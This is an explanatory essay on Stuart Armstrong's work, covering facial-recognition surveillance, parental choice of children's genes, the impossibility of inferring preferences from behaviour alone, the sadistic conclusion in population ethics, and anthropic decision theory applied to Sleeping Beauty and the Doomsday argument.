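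Armstrong's political forecast has been more accurate than his technical one. Mark Rowley, the head of the Metropolitan Police, argues in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) that policing will fail without such technology, and the government is paying to triple the number of camera vans. Jaffer (2026) reports in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* that politicians have gone ahead although polls show that most Londoners have concerns.

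The same events count against his advice to surrender early. The campaign group Big Brother Watch told the police to stop using the cameras until Parliament had passed a law on them. In November 2026 the government promised a law limiting the cameras to places where officers believe wanted people could be, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using them. The cameras are still spreading, but opponents who refused to surrender may have helped win the kind of influence that Armstrong expected surrender to bring.

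### Who should choose a child's genes?

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "genetic supermarket" where parents freely select their children's traits, as Philosophy Now's *Off The Peg Offspring in the Genetic Supermarket* recounts. Nozick liked that nobody would centrally decide what future people should be like. In his 2013 post *In the genetic supermarket, should parents be allowed to buy?*, Armstrong supposes that the products are safe and effective, and asks why we usually let people choose for themselves. He gives three reasons. Liberty entitles people to do what they want with themselves. They know their own preferences much better than anyone else, which is partly why communist command economies failed. And they learn from experience, so bad products disappear from the market.

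Armstrong argues that none of these reasons applies to parents choosing their children's genes. The parents are choosing for somebody else, so the argument from liberty doesn't apply. They can't know the child's preferences, because the child doesn't exist yet. They also can't learn from experience, since hardly anyone has ten or twenty children and the main effects take decades to appear.

He had used the point about experience in an earlier post, *Why are we not much, much, much better at parenting?*, which he dedicated to a daughter about to be born. He argued that companies sell parents plenty of pushchairs and baby monitors, but parents with one or two children can't tell which ways of raising children work, so they don't know what else to ask companies for. Governments are good at enforcing simple rules against abuse and truancy but bad at helping children flourish. Scientists would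 have to wait more than eighteen years for the results of an experiment, and the results would be less useful by then because the world would have changed.

Several readers told him to read *The Nurture Assumption*, in which the psychologist Judith Rich Harris argues that parents have little lasting effect on their children's personalities. Armstrong replied that he was asking whether parents could have much more influence than they do now. The distinction is fair, because studies of existing families can't measure the effect of a method that no family uses. But it also leaves him with little evidence that better methods exist.

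He thinks even love gives parents no advantage over "a faceless bureaucrat" in the genetic supermarket. Parents would have to ask experts what each genetic change does, and the bureaucrat can follow expert advice just as well. If one change makes a child both happier and cleverer than another does, the bureaucrat will choose it. If one makes children happier and the other makes them cleverer, loving parents will differ over which to choose, so love doesn't determine the choice.

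That argument shows that parents are no better than the bureaucrat at hard choices, but not that they are worse. The best reply on parents' behalf is that when experts can't say which option is better, somebody has to decide what matters in a life, and an official would decide it for a whole generation. A reader made part of this reply, noting that experts' errors spread through the entire population while parents' errors affect only a small group. The response underneath was that experts' improvements spread just as widely. But when parents choose differently, people can eventually compare the results, copy what went well and avoid what didn't, which they couldn't do if every child got the same change.

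Armstrong partly accepts this reply. He says a somewhat stronger argument is that parental choice denies governments the power to shape the next generation. He gives similar weight to the case of parents from a distinct culture, such as deaf people who plan to raise a child among other deaf people. He expects a compromise in which the government sets minimum standards of health and happiness and parents choose among the permitted options.

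*The principle of genomic liberty*, a post on LessWrong, defends parents by asking instead when a parent's choice is bad enough to justify state force. It concludes that most choices won't be, so a bureaucrat who would choose slightly better still has no right to take over. Armstrong also dismisses as selfish the idea that parents might agree to have children only if they can shape them. In *Advantage, Authority, Autonomy and Continuity*, Brighouse and Swift (2015) defend a "dual-interest" view, in which adults' interest in being parents counts alongside children's interests. This view answers the charge of selfishness, but it is a weak basis for a right to choose genes, because Brighouse and Swift make only modest claims about parents' rights.

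The compromise Armstrong expects fits a general theory he had set out in *State versus parental authority* (2013). He noticed that the state has authority in just those areas where it is effective, although people defend the division of power between parents and the state by appealing to rights. The state can set minimum standards for schools and supply vaccines, but it can't provide affection. It acts against blatant physical abuse because social workers can see bruises. They can rarely detect emotional abuse, so parents have much more freedom there, although the harm may be as great.

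A reader proposed testing this by imagining that brain scans could show whether parents had bonded with their child, and that a drug could strengthen the bond. If Armstrong is right, governments will promote the drug once the scans make weak bonding easy to detect. Religious upbringing is already a difficult case for him, because governments could easily close religious schools, but many allow or even fund them. Swift, writing alone in the Journal of Practical Ethics, treats the limits of parents' authority over religion as a matter of principle, not of what officials can practically do.

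### What behaviour reveals about preferences

In his remark about command economies, Armstrong assumes that outsiders have trouble working out what people want. AI researchers face the same problem in value learning, where an AI system tries to infer what people want from what they do and say. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the problem is harder than it looks, because people make mistakes and an observer has to guess both their goals and their errors.

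Suppose that Ann takes cake instead of salad every day at lunch. At least four explanations fit:

| What Ann wants | How she decides | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | Takes what she wants most | Takes cake |
| Salad | Takes what she wants least | Takes cake |
| Nothing in particular | Takes cake whatever her goals are | Takes cake |
| Salad, for her health | Gives too much weight to immediate pleasure | Takes cake |

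In the last case, salad might be worth 10 to Ann and cake 6, but at the counter she doubles the value of anything sweet, so cake counts as 12. A helper who thinks she wants cake should bring her some, and one who thinks she is weak-willed should hide it. Watching her for longer doesn't settle which helper is right. If she crosses the street to avoid a bakery, we would suspect she is resisting temptation, but a woman who loved bakeries and always did what she wanted least would also cross the street.

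Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person's goals with a reward function, which scores each action in each situation. A "planner" represents how the person reasons, errors included, and turns the reward function into a policy, a complete rule for what the person does in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit the person's behaviour if together they produce the person's policy. Any reward function can fit, because one possible planner produces that policy regardless of the reward function. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any goals. Universal surveillance wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes an observer who knows the person's policy perfectly.

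Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits their data, a rule known as Occam's razor, but that rule fails here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits contains enough information to work out π, so it can't be much simpler than π. But a few extra lines of code turn π into an absurd explanation, such as a person with no goals who just follows π, or a perfectly rational person whose only goal is to do exactly what π prescribes. These absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be.

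Occam's razor also doesn't distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite. If the true explanation is (p, R), then a person with the goals −R who always reasons as if those goals were reversed behaves identically, and the program needs only a couple more minus signs. An AI system that accepted this version would work towards whatever the person most wanted to avoid.

The proof applies only to "reasonable" programming languages, because anyone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. Their evidence is that human errors are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of a person would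 have to include the size of every such bias.

The result supports what Armstrong wrote about command economies. A planner who recorded every purchase still couldn't deduce what the citizens wanted, though the citizens themselves have at least some idea. But he and Mindermann are less confident about self-knowledge than he was on the blog. People give different accounts of their values if an interviewer changes the order of the questions, and they overlook their biases, so an AI system can't simply take their word for what they want. None of this helps parents in the genetic supermarket, since an unborn child has no behaviour or opinions to learn from.

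People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share assumptions about what people tend to want and how they tend to go wrong, and that we didn't learn these from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and argue that AI systems need some too. For example, developers who train chatbots on people's ratings already assume that people mostly prefer the answers they rate highly.

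In a later version of the paper, Armstrong and Mindermann describe an anonymous 2019 conference submission as a promising first try at a more flexible approach. Its system starts by assuming that a person is roughly rational, then adjusts to the mistakes the person keeps making. There would be good reason for such a system to reject the idea that Ann always takes what she wants least, but it would be much harder for the system to tell whether she likes cake best or wishes she could resist it.

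## What did he argue about creating new people, and how does it connect with his work on probability?

In his post on the genetic supermarket, Armstrong assumed that the children would be born. In *Embracing the “sadistic” conclusion*, from February 2014, he asked when it is good to create people at all, and defended the answer named in the title. It is his only post under the blog's *Population Ethics* tag. One of the main choices in that field is whether to add up people's welfare or average it. In a paper on probability that Armstrong first released in 2011, the same choice determines how someone should bet on a coin.

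### Three conclusions nobody wants

Philosophers who compare populations usually give each life a number for its welfare. A life at zero is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it, and a life above zero is worth living. Suppose a world contains 100 people, each with a welfare of 10.

On the total view, the better population is the one with more total welfare. The 100 people have 1,000 units in all. A population of 10,001 people with 0.1 units each has 1,000.1, so it counts as better, although every life in it is barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and pictured such a life as one of potatoes and Muzak.

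The average view avoids that result, since 10 is far more than 0.1, but it has a strange consequence when people join the original 100. Adding one person at −5 lowers the average to about 9.85, while adding 100 people at 1 lowers it to 5.5. By average welfare, it is therefore better to add the person whose life is worse than nothing, a result known as the sadistic conclusion.

The anti-egalitarian conclusion is that an unequal population can be better than an equal one of the same size, even though it has less total welfare. The philosopher Theodore Sider devised a theory with this result and rejected it for that reason. In his theory, the best-off person's welfare counts in full, and the welfare of each next best-off person has a fixed fraction of the weight of the one before. If the fraction is a half, two people at 10 score 10 + 5 = 15. One person at 14 and another at 4 score 14 + 2 =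 16, although the total has fallen from 20 to 18. Armstrong describes a milder version, in which the total stays the same.

Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, proved that no theory that ranks all populations by welfare alone can avoid all three conclusions, given these assumptions:

- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is better off than everyone in the other, the one with the better-off people is better.
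- If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than those already there, it is at least as bad to add more people who are worse off still.
- Some number of excellent lives can make up for one slightly bad life. More exactly, adding that many excellent lives and the bad one is at least as good as adding the same number of people in all, each with a life barely worth living.

The proof ranks a chain of populations until the ranking contradicts itself. Suppose a theory avoids all three conclusions. To avoid the repugnant conclusion, it must rank some excellent population as at least as good as any number of barely worthwhile lives. Let that population be the 100 people at 10, and suppose 100 excellent lives are also enough to make up for one slightly bad life. Then each population in the table is at least as good as the one below it.

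| | Population | Why it is at least as good as the next |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20,200 people at 0.2 | B is unequal and has a lower average |
| B | 200 people at 10 and 20,000 at 0.1 | B adds good lives where C adds a bad one |
| C | 200 people at 10 and one just below 0 | 100 excellent lives make up for the bad one |
| D | 100 people at 10 and 101 at 0.4 | See below |
| E | 100 people at 10 and 20,100 at 0.3 | |

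The step from D to E needs a longer argument. The 100 people at 10, on their own, are at least as good as 20,200 people at 0.4, and that equal population is at least as good as E, which is unequal and has a lower average. So E is no better than the original 100. If adding the 101 people in D does no harm, D is at least as good as E. If it does harm, adding far more people at a lower level is at least as bad, so D is still at least as good as E. The chain therefore implies that A is at least as good as E. But A and E are the same size and everyone in E is better off than everyone in A, so E must be better.

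A theory that ranks populations by their worst-off members avoids all three conclusions, but only by dropping the assumption about excellent lives. *Revisiting variable value population principles* cites a proof by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson that, under a mild condition, any theory that ranks populations of equal size as utilitarianism does implies at least one of the repugnant and sadistic conclusions.

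### Armstrong's defence

Armstrong disliked the repugnant conclusion and had planned to reject it by reluctantly accepting the sadistic conclusion. He then decided that the sadistic conclusion was "practically void of content". He objects first to the name, because a sadist enjoys suffering, while under almost every theory with this implication the victim's life is a misfortune and anyone who can help should do so. Under some of these theories, such as egalitarian ones, helping the victim is more urgent than it is under total utilitarianism. The victim's existence might be the least bad option only when nobody can help.

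His main argument starts from the premise, which many people believe, that it is bad to create a large, permanent underclass whose members have lives just above zero. Bad outcomes come in degrees, so some other outcome must be slightly less bad than this one. Creating a single person with a life slightly below zero is one example, but any outcome of the right badness would do, so the comparison doesn't depend on there being a victim. Armstrong concludes that, for most theories, the sadistic conclusion amounts only to the claim that creating an underclass with slightly worthwhile lives can be bad, which is what the two sides already disagreed about.

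The average view partly supports Armstrong. Adding the person at −5 lowers the average from 10 to 9.85, so the best choice is to add nobody. But the people ranked below the sufferer needn't be an underclass. Adding 100 people at 9.6 would lower the average further, to 9.8, so on the average view it is better to add the sufferer than 100 people with excellent lives. Arrhenius makes the same complaint about a theory by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, which behaves like the average view when populations are large. For theories of this kind, Armstrong's translation leaves out the most shocking part.

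Critical-level utilitarianism fits his description better. It subtracts a fixed amount from the value of each life before adding them up, so lives just above zero count as losses and excellent lives always count as gains. With a critical level of 2, each person at 1 counts as −1, and 101 of them count as −101. One person in agony at −98 counts as −100, so creating that person would be better than creating the 101. Armstrong chose a victim "a tiny bit below" the line, which makes the conclusion look much milder than it can be.

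### What readers objected to

The first reader to comment on the blog said that adding a life not worth living, with no other effects, can never improve the world, and that any theory that says otherwise refutes itself. Armstrong agreed, but said that no serious theory has this implication. The reader replied that, according to Arrhenius, Ng's theory does. The average view does too, because adding someone with a welfare of −5 to a population of 100 people at −10 raises the average. *How Important Is Population Ethics?*, published on the same blog that October, calls this kind of case a "devastating objection" to the average view, and notes that many economists assume that view. Armstrong's reply works only if neither Ng's theory nor the average view is serious.

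The reader then asked why creating one victim shouldn't always be worse than creating any number of people with barely worthwhile lives, since only the victim is wronged. Armstrong answered that lives just above and just below zero differ very little. A stubbed toe or an extra cookie is enough to move someone across the line. That is a good reason not to give the line enormous weight, but it doesn't help with the person at −98, whose life no number of small pleasures would make worth living. The reader's idea of a firm moral limit remains attractive in that case.

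On LessWrong, a reader objected to Armstrong's example of an underclass. Being in an underclass makes people's lives worse, and its existence may hurt everyone else, so the example makes it easy to double-count harms that the welfare numbers should already include. The reader proposed a cleaner test, in which the worse-off people live entirely apart and neither group knows the other exists. Armstrong replied that he had chosen a charged example deliberately, partly because he thinks equality matters somewhat in itself, and partly because the debate had become too clinical. To show what "barely worth living" means, he described a village woman whose rapist forces her to marry him, who outlives her children and dies alone in great pain. The reader thought such a life was far from worth living. If so, our horror at it is no evidence against creating people whose lives are worth living.

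The reader's test is better because it distinguishes disliking inequality within a society from believing that modestly good lives make the world worse. Armstrong's argument depends on that belief, but his example mostly supports the dislike of inequality.

Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum repeated the point about the underclass. One started writing a rebuttal, then read Armstrong's replies on the blog and decided that he didn't really accept the sadistic conclusion, but only thought it less bad than the repugnant one. This is nearly right, but Armstrong does accept Arrhenius's sadistic conclusion, which compares two ways of adding people. He rejects the stronger claim that adding a miserable life can be better than adding nobody.

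Armstrong's response to the conclusion's name is therefore much stronger than his response to the theorem. He can legitimately answer Arrhenius by accepting one of the three conclusions, but he then needs a theory of when adding a worthwhile life is bad, and he didn't have one. On LessWrong he listed features he would want, including an asymmetry between birth and death and perhaps some value for diversity, but admitted that they were far from a complete theory.

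### Is the repugnant conclusion worth avoiding?

Armstrong had reason to accept the sadistic conclusion only if the repugnant conclusion is worse. In 2021, 29 philosophers, economists and demographers, including Spears, Zuber, Ng and Armstrong's FHI colleague Toby Ord, said in *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion* that a theory may imply the repugnant conclusion and still be adequate. Their reasons differed, according to Spears (2021). Some think the conclusion is true, some think it would matter little if it were, and others think it makes no sense.

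Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that the statement offered few new arguments and relied on its signatories' reputations. Spears replied that it takes a substantive position, and that joint statements about method are common in other fields. The complaint is fair on whether the repugnant conclusion is true, since a list of names can't settle that. But the statement does show that Armstrong couldn't assume everyone agreed on the need to avoid the conclusion. *Weak repugnant conclusion need not be so repugnant given fixed resources*, a LessWrong post that appears to be his, gives another reason for rejecting the total view. Under that view, there is nothing wrong with painlessly killing someone by surprise if an equally happy person replaces them. This objection would still apply if the repugnant conclusion were true.

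### Sleeping Beauty and the price of a coupon

Armstrong's known blog posts don't discuss anthropic reasoning, but his paper *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011, revised 2017) returns to the choice between totals and averages.

The paper is about the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Experimenters toss a fair coin, put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and wake her on Monday. If the coin fell heads, they never wake her again. If it fell tails, they give her a drug that makes her forget Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she can't tell which day it is. The puzzle is how likely she should think it is that the coin fell tails.

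Halfers say the probability of tails is 1/2, because she always knew she would wake, so she has learned nothing. Thirders, named for the 1/3 they give to heads, say it is 2/3, because there are three possible wakings that feel exactly alike and two of them follow tails. Both answers have awkward consequences. If a halfer learns that it is Monday, the usual rule for updating beliefs raises her probability of heads to 2/3, although she would have woken on Monday either way. A thirder changes her probability for a fair coin merely because she woke up as expected.

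Counting results doesn't settle the matter, because someone who always guesses tails would be right in about half the runs of the experiment but about two thirds of the wakings. In 1,000 runs, the coin would land tails about 500 times, and about 1,000 of the 1,500 wakings would follow tails. Armstrong concludes that probability is the wrong tool here and asks instead what Beauty should do.

Suppose that at every waking she may pay £x for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin fell tails. Her wakings are identical, so she will make the same choice each time. On Sunday she can work out which rule she wants to follow:

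- If she adds up the gains, heads costs her x and tails brings 2(1 − x). The expected result is ½(−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2, so she should buy below 2/3.
- If she averages the gains over the wakings, tails brings only 1 − x. The expected result is ½(−x) + ½(1 − x) = ½ − x, so she should buy below 1/2.

At 60 pence, for example, she expects to gain 10 pence if she adds and to lose 10 pence if she averages. The adder bets like a thirder and the averager like a halfer, though they agree on the facts of the experiment and disagree only about whether a gain to two people is worth twice as much as a gain to one. In another version of the puzzle, a machine creates one copy of Beauty on heads and two on tails, so the number of people who exist can vary, as it does in population ethics.

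A Beauty can pay up to 2/3 without holding the total view of ethics. If she gives all her winnings to one cause, she will add them up, because the cause receives two payments on tails. Someone like Armstrong, who rejects the total view, could therefore still bet like a thirder. How much a selfish Beauty pays depends on what she counts as herself. She pays up to 1/2 if she cares about whichever copy the machine creates on heads, and up to 2/3 if she cares only about one particular copy, who might not exist on heads.

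A familiar weakness of averaging also affects the bets, because what Beauty should pay depends on people the bet can't affect. If she averages over everyone she cares about, including n people outside the experiment, her highest price is 2(1 + n)/(4 + 3n), which is 50 pence when n is 0, about 65 pence when n is 10, and close to 67 pence when n is very large. Halfers have long had a similar problem, because their probabilities depend on whom they include in the "reference class" of observers they might have been.

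### Doomsday and the confident philosopher

Armstrong applies the same method to the Doomsday argument, which uses halfer-style reasoning to predict that humanity will die out soon. According to the argument, if we are equally likely to be any of the humans who ever live, our early position would be surprising in a very long history, so history will probably be short. Armstrong turns this into a choice between a coupon that pays £1 if humanity survives and grows large and one that pays £1 on an unrelated event with the same probability. Someone who cares about average welfare will choose the unrelated coupon, because it may pay out in a small population, where £1 raises the average more. The choice reflects how averages work, though it looks like pessimism about survival. Armstrong concludes that we have no reason to fear extinction more than the ordinary evidence suggests.

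Thirders have the opposite difficulty. Nick Bostrom imagined a philosopher who tells physicists they needn't run an experiment to find out which of two universes is real, because it is almost certainly the one with a trillion trillion times as many observers. According to Armstrong, a selfish philosopher should bet on the two universes at even odds. One who adds up everyone's gains should accept odds of a trillion trillion to one, because in the larger universe a trillion trillion copies would win the same bet. Armstrong finds this no stranger than any other gamble on a huge gain at a tiny probability. But the bet depends on letting the number of people outweigh everything else, which is also what people object to in the repugnant conclusion.

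### The objection about causes, and the question of belief

The obvious opponent is a causal decision theorist, someone who counts only what a choice brings about. Buying a coupon on Monday doesn't cause Beauty to buy one on Tuesday, so why should she count both? An evidential decision theorist would count both, because her choice now is good evidence of her choice at the other waking. For a Beauty who adds up gains, the highest price depends on this as well as on her beliefs:

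| Her probability of tails | What she counts | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | This purchase only | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | Both purchases | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | This purchase only | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | Both purchases | 4/5 |

A price of 2/3 therefore doesn't show what Beauty believes or how she decides. Armstrong replies to the causal theorist that any agent would want others, and her own later selves, to treat their choices as linked, so agents could regard the link as a deal that benefits them all. This is persuasive when Beauty can commit herself on Sunday. Copies that a machine has just made had no earlier chance to commit, so to include them Armstrong has to assume that a problem's history makes no difference to the right decision. A causal theorist can reply that whether an agent had the chance to commit does make a difference.

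Armstrong proposes that agents who are not identical look for beliefs about each other that come true when both hold them. Two identical agents will choose alike whatever they believe, so the belief that they will choose alike comes true and the belief that they will choose differently is false. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-fulfilling belief with anyone who would do the same, then picks the best action using the ordinary probabilities. Armstrong leaves open how agents with different aims should divide the gains.

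A deeper objection is that this tells Beauty what to pay but not what to believe about the coin, which she could wonder about even if she had nothing to buy. Philosophers have tried to get the answer from bets. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) notes that arguments about bets that guarantee a loss generally favour thirders, but it also describes a game by Shaw, who argues that thirders choose wrongly in it under either decision theory. Armstrong answered such arguments well by pointing out that they depend on an assumption about how much Beauty, at each waking, cares about herself at the others, so they can't settle the probability on their own.

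Later work has tried to give belief a role again. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines whether suitable beliefs about where she is and what her later selves will do could lead a causal decision theorist to the policy that looks best in advance. In the coupon case they can, since a causal decision theorist who gives tails a probability of 2/3 pays exactly what Beauty wanted on Sunday. Armstrong later returned to the probabilities on LessWrong and treated the rival answers as correct answers to different questions, such as how often tails comes up per waking and how often per run of the experiment.
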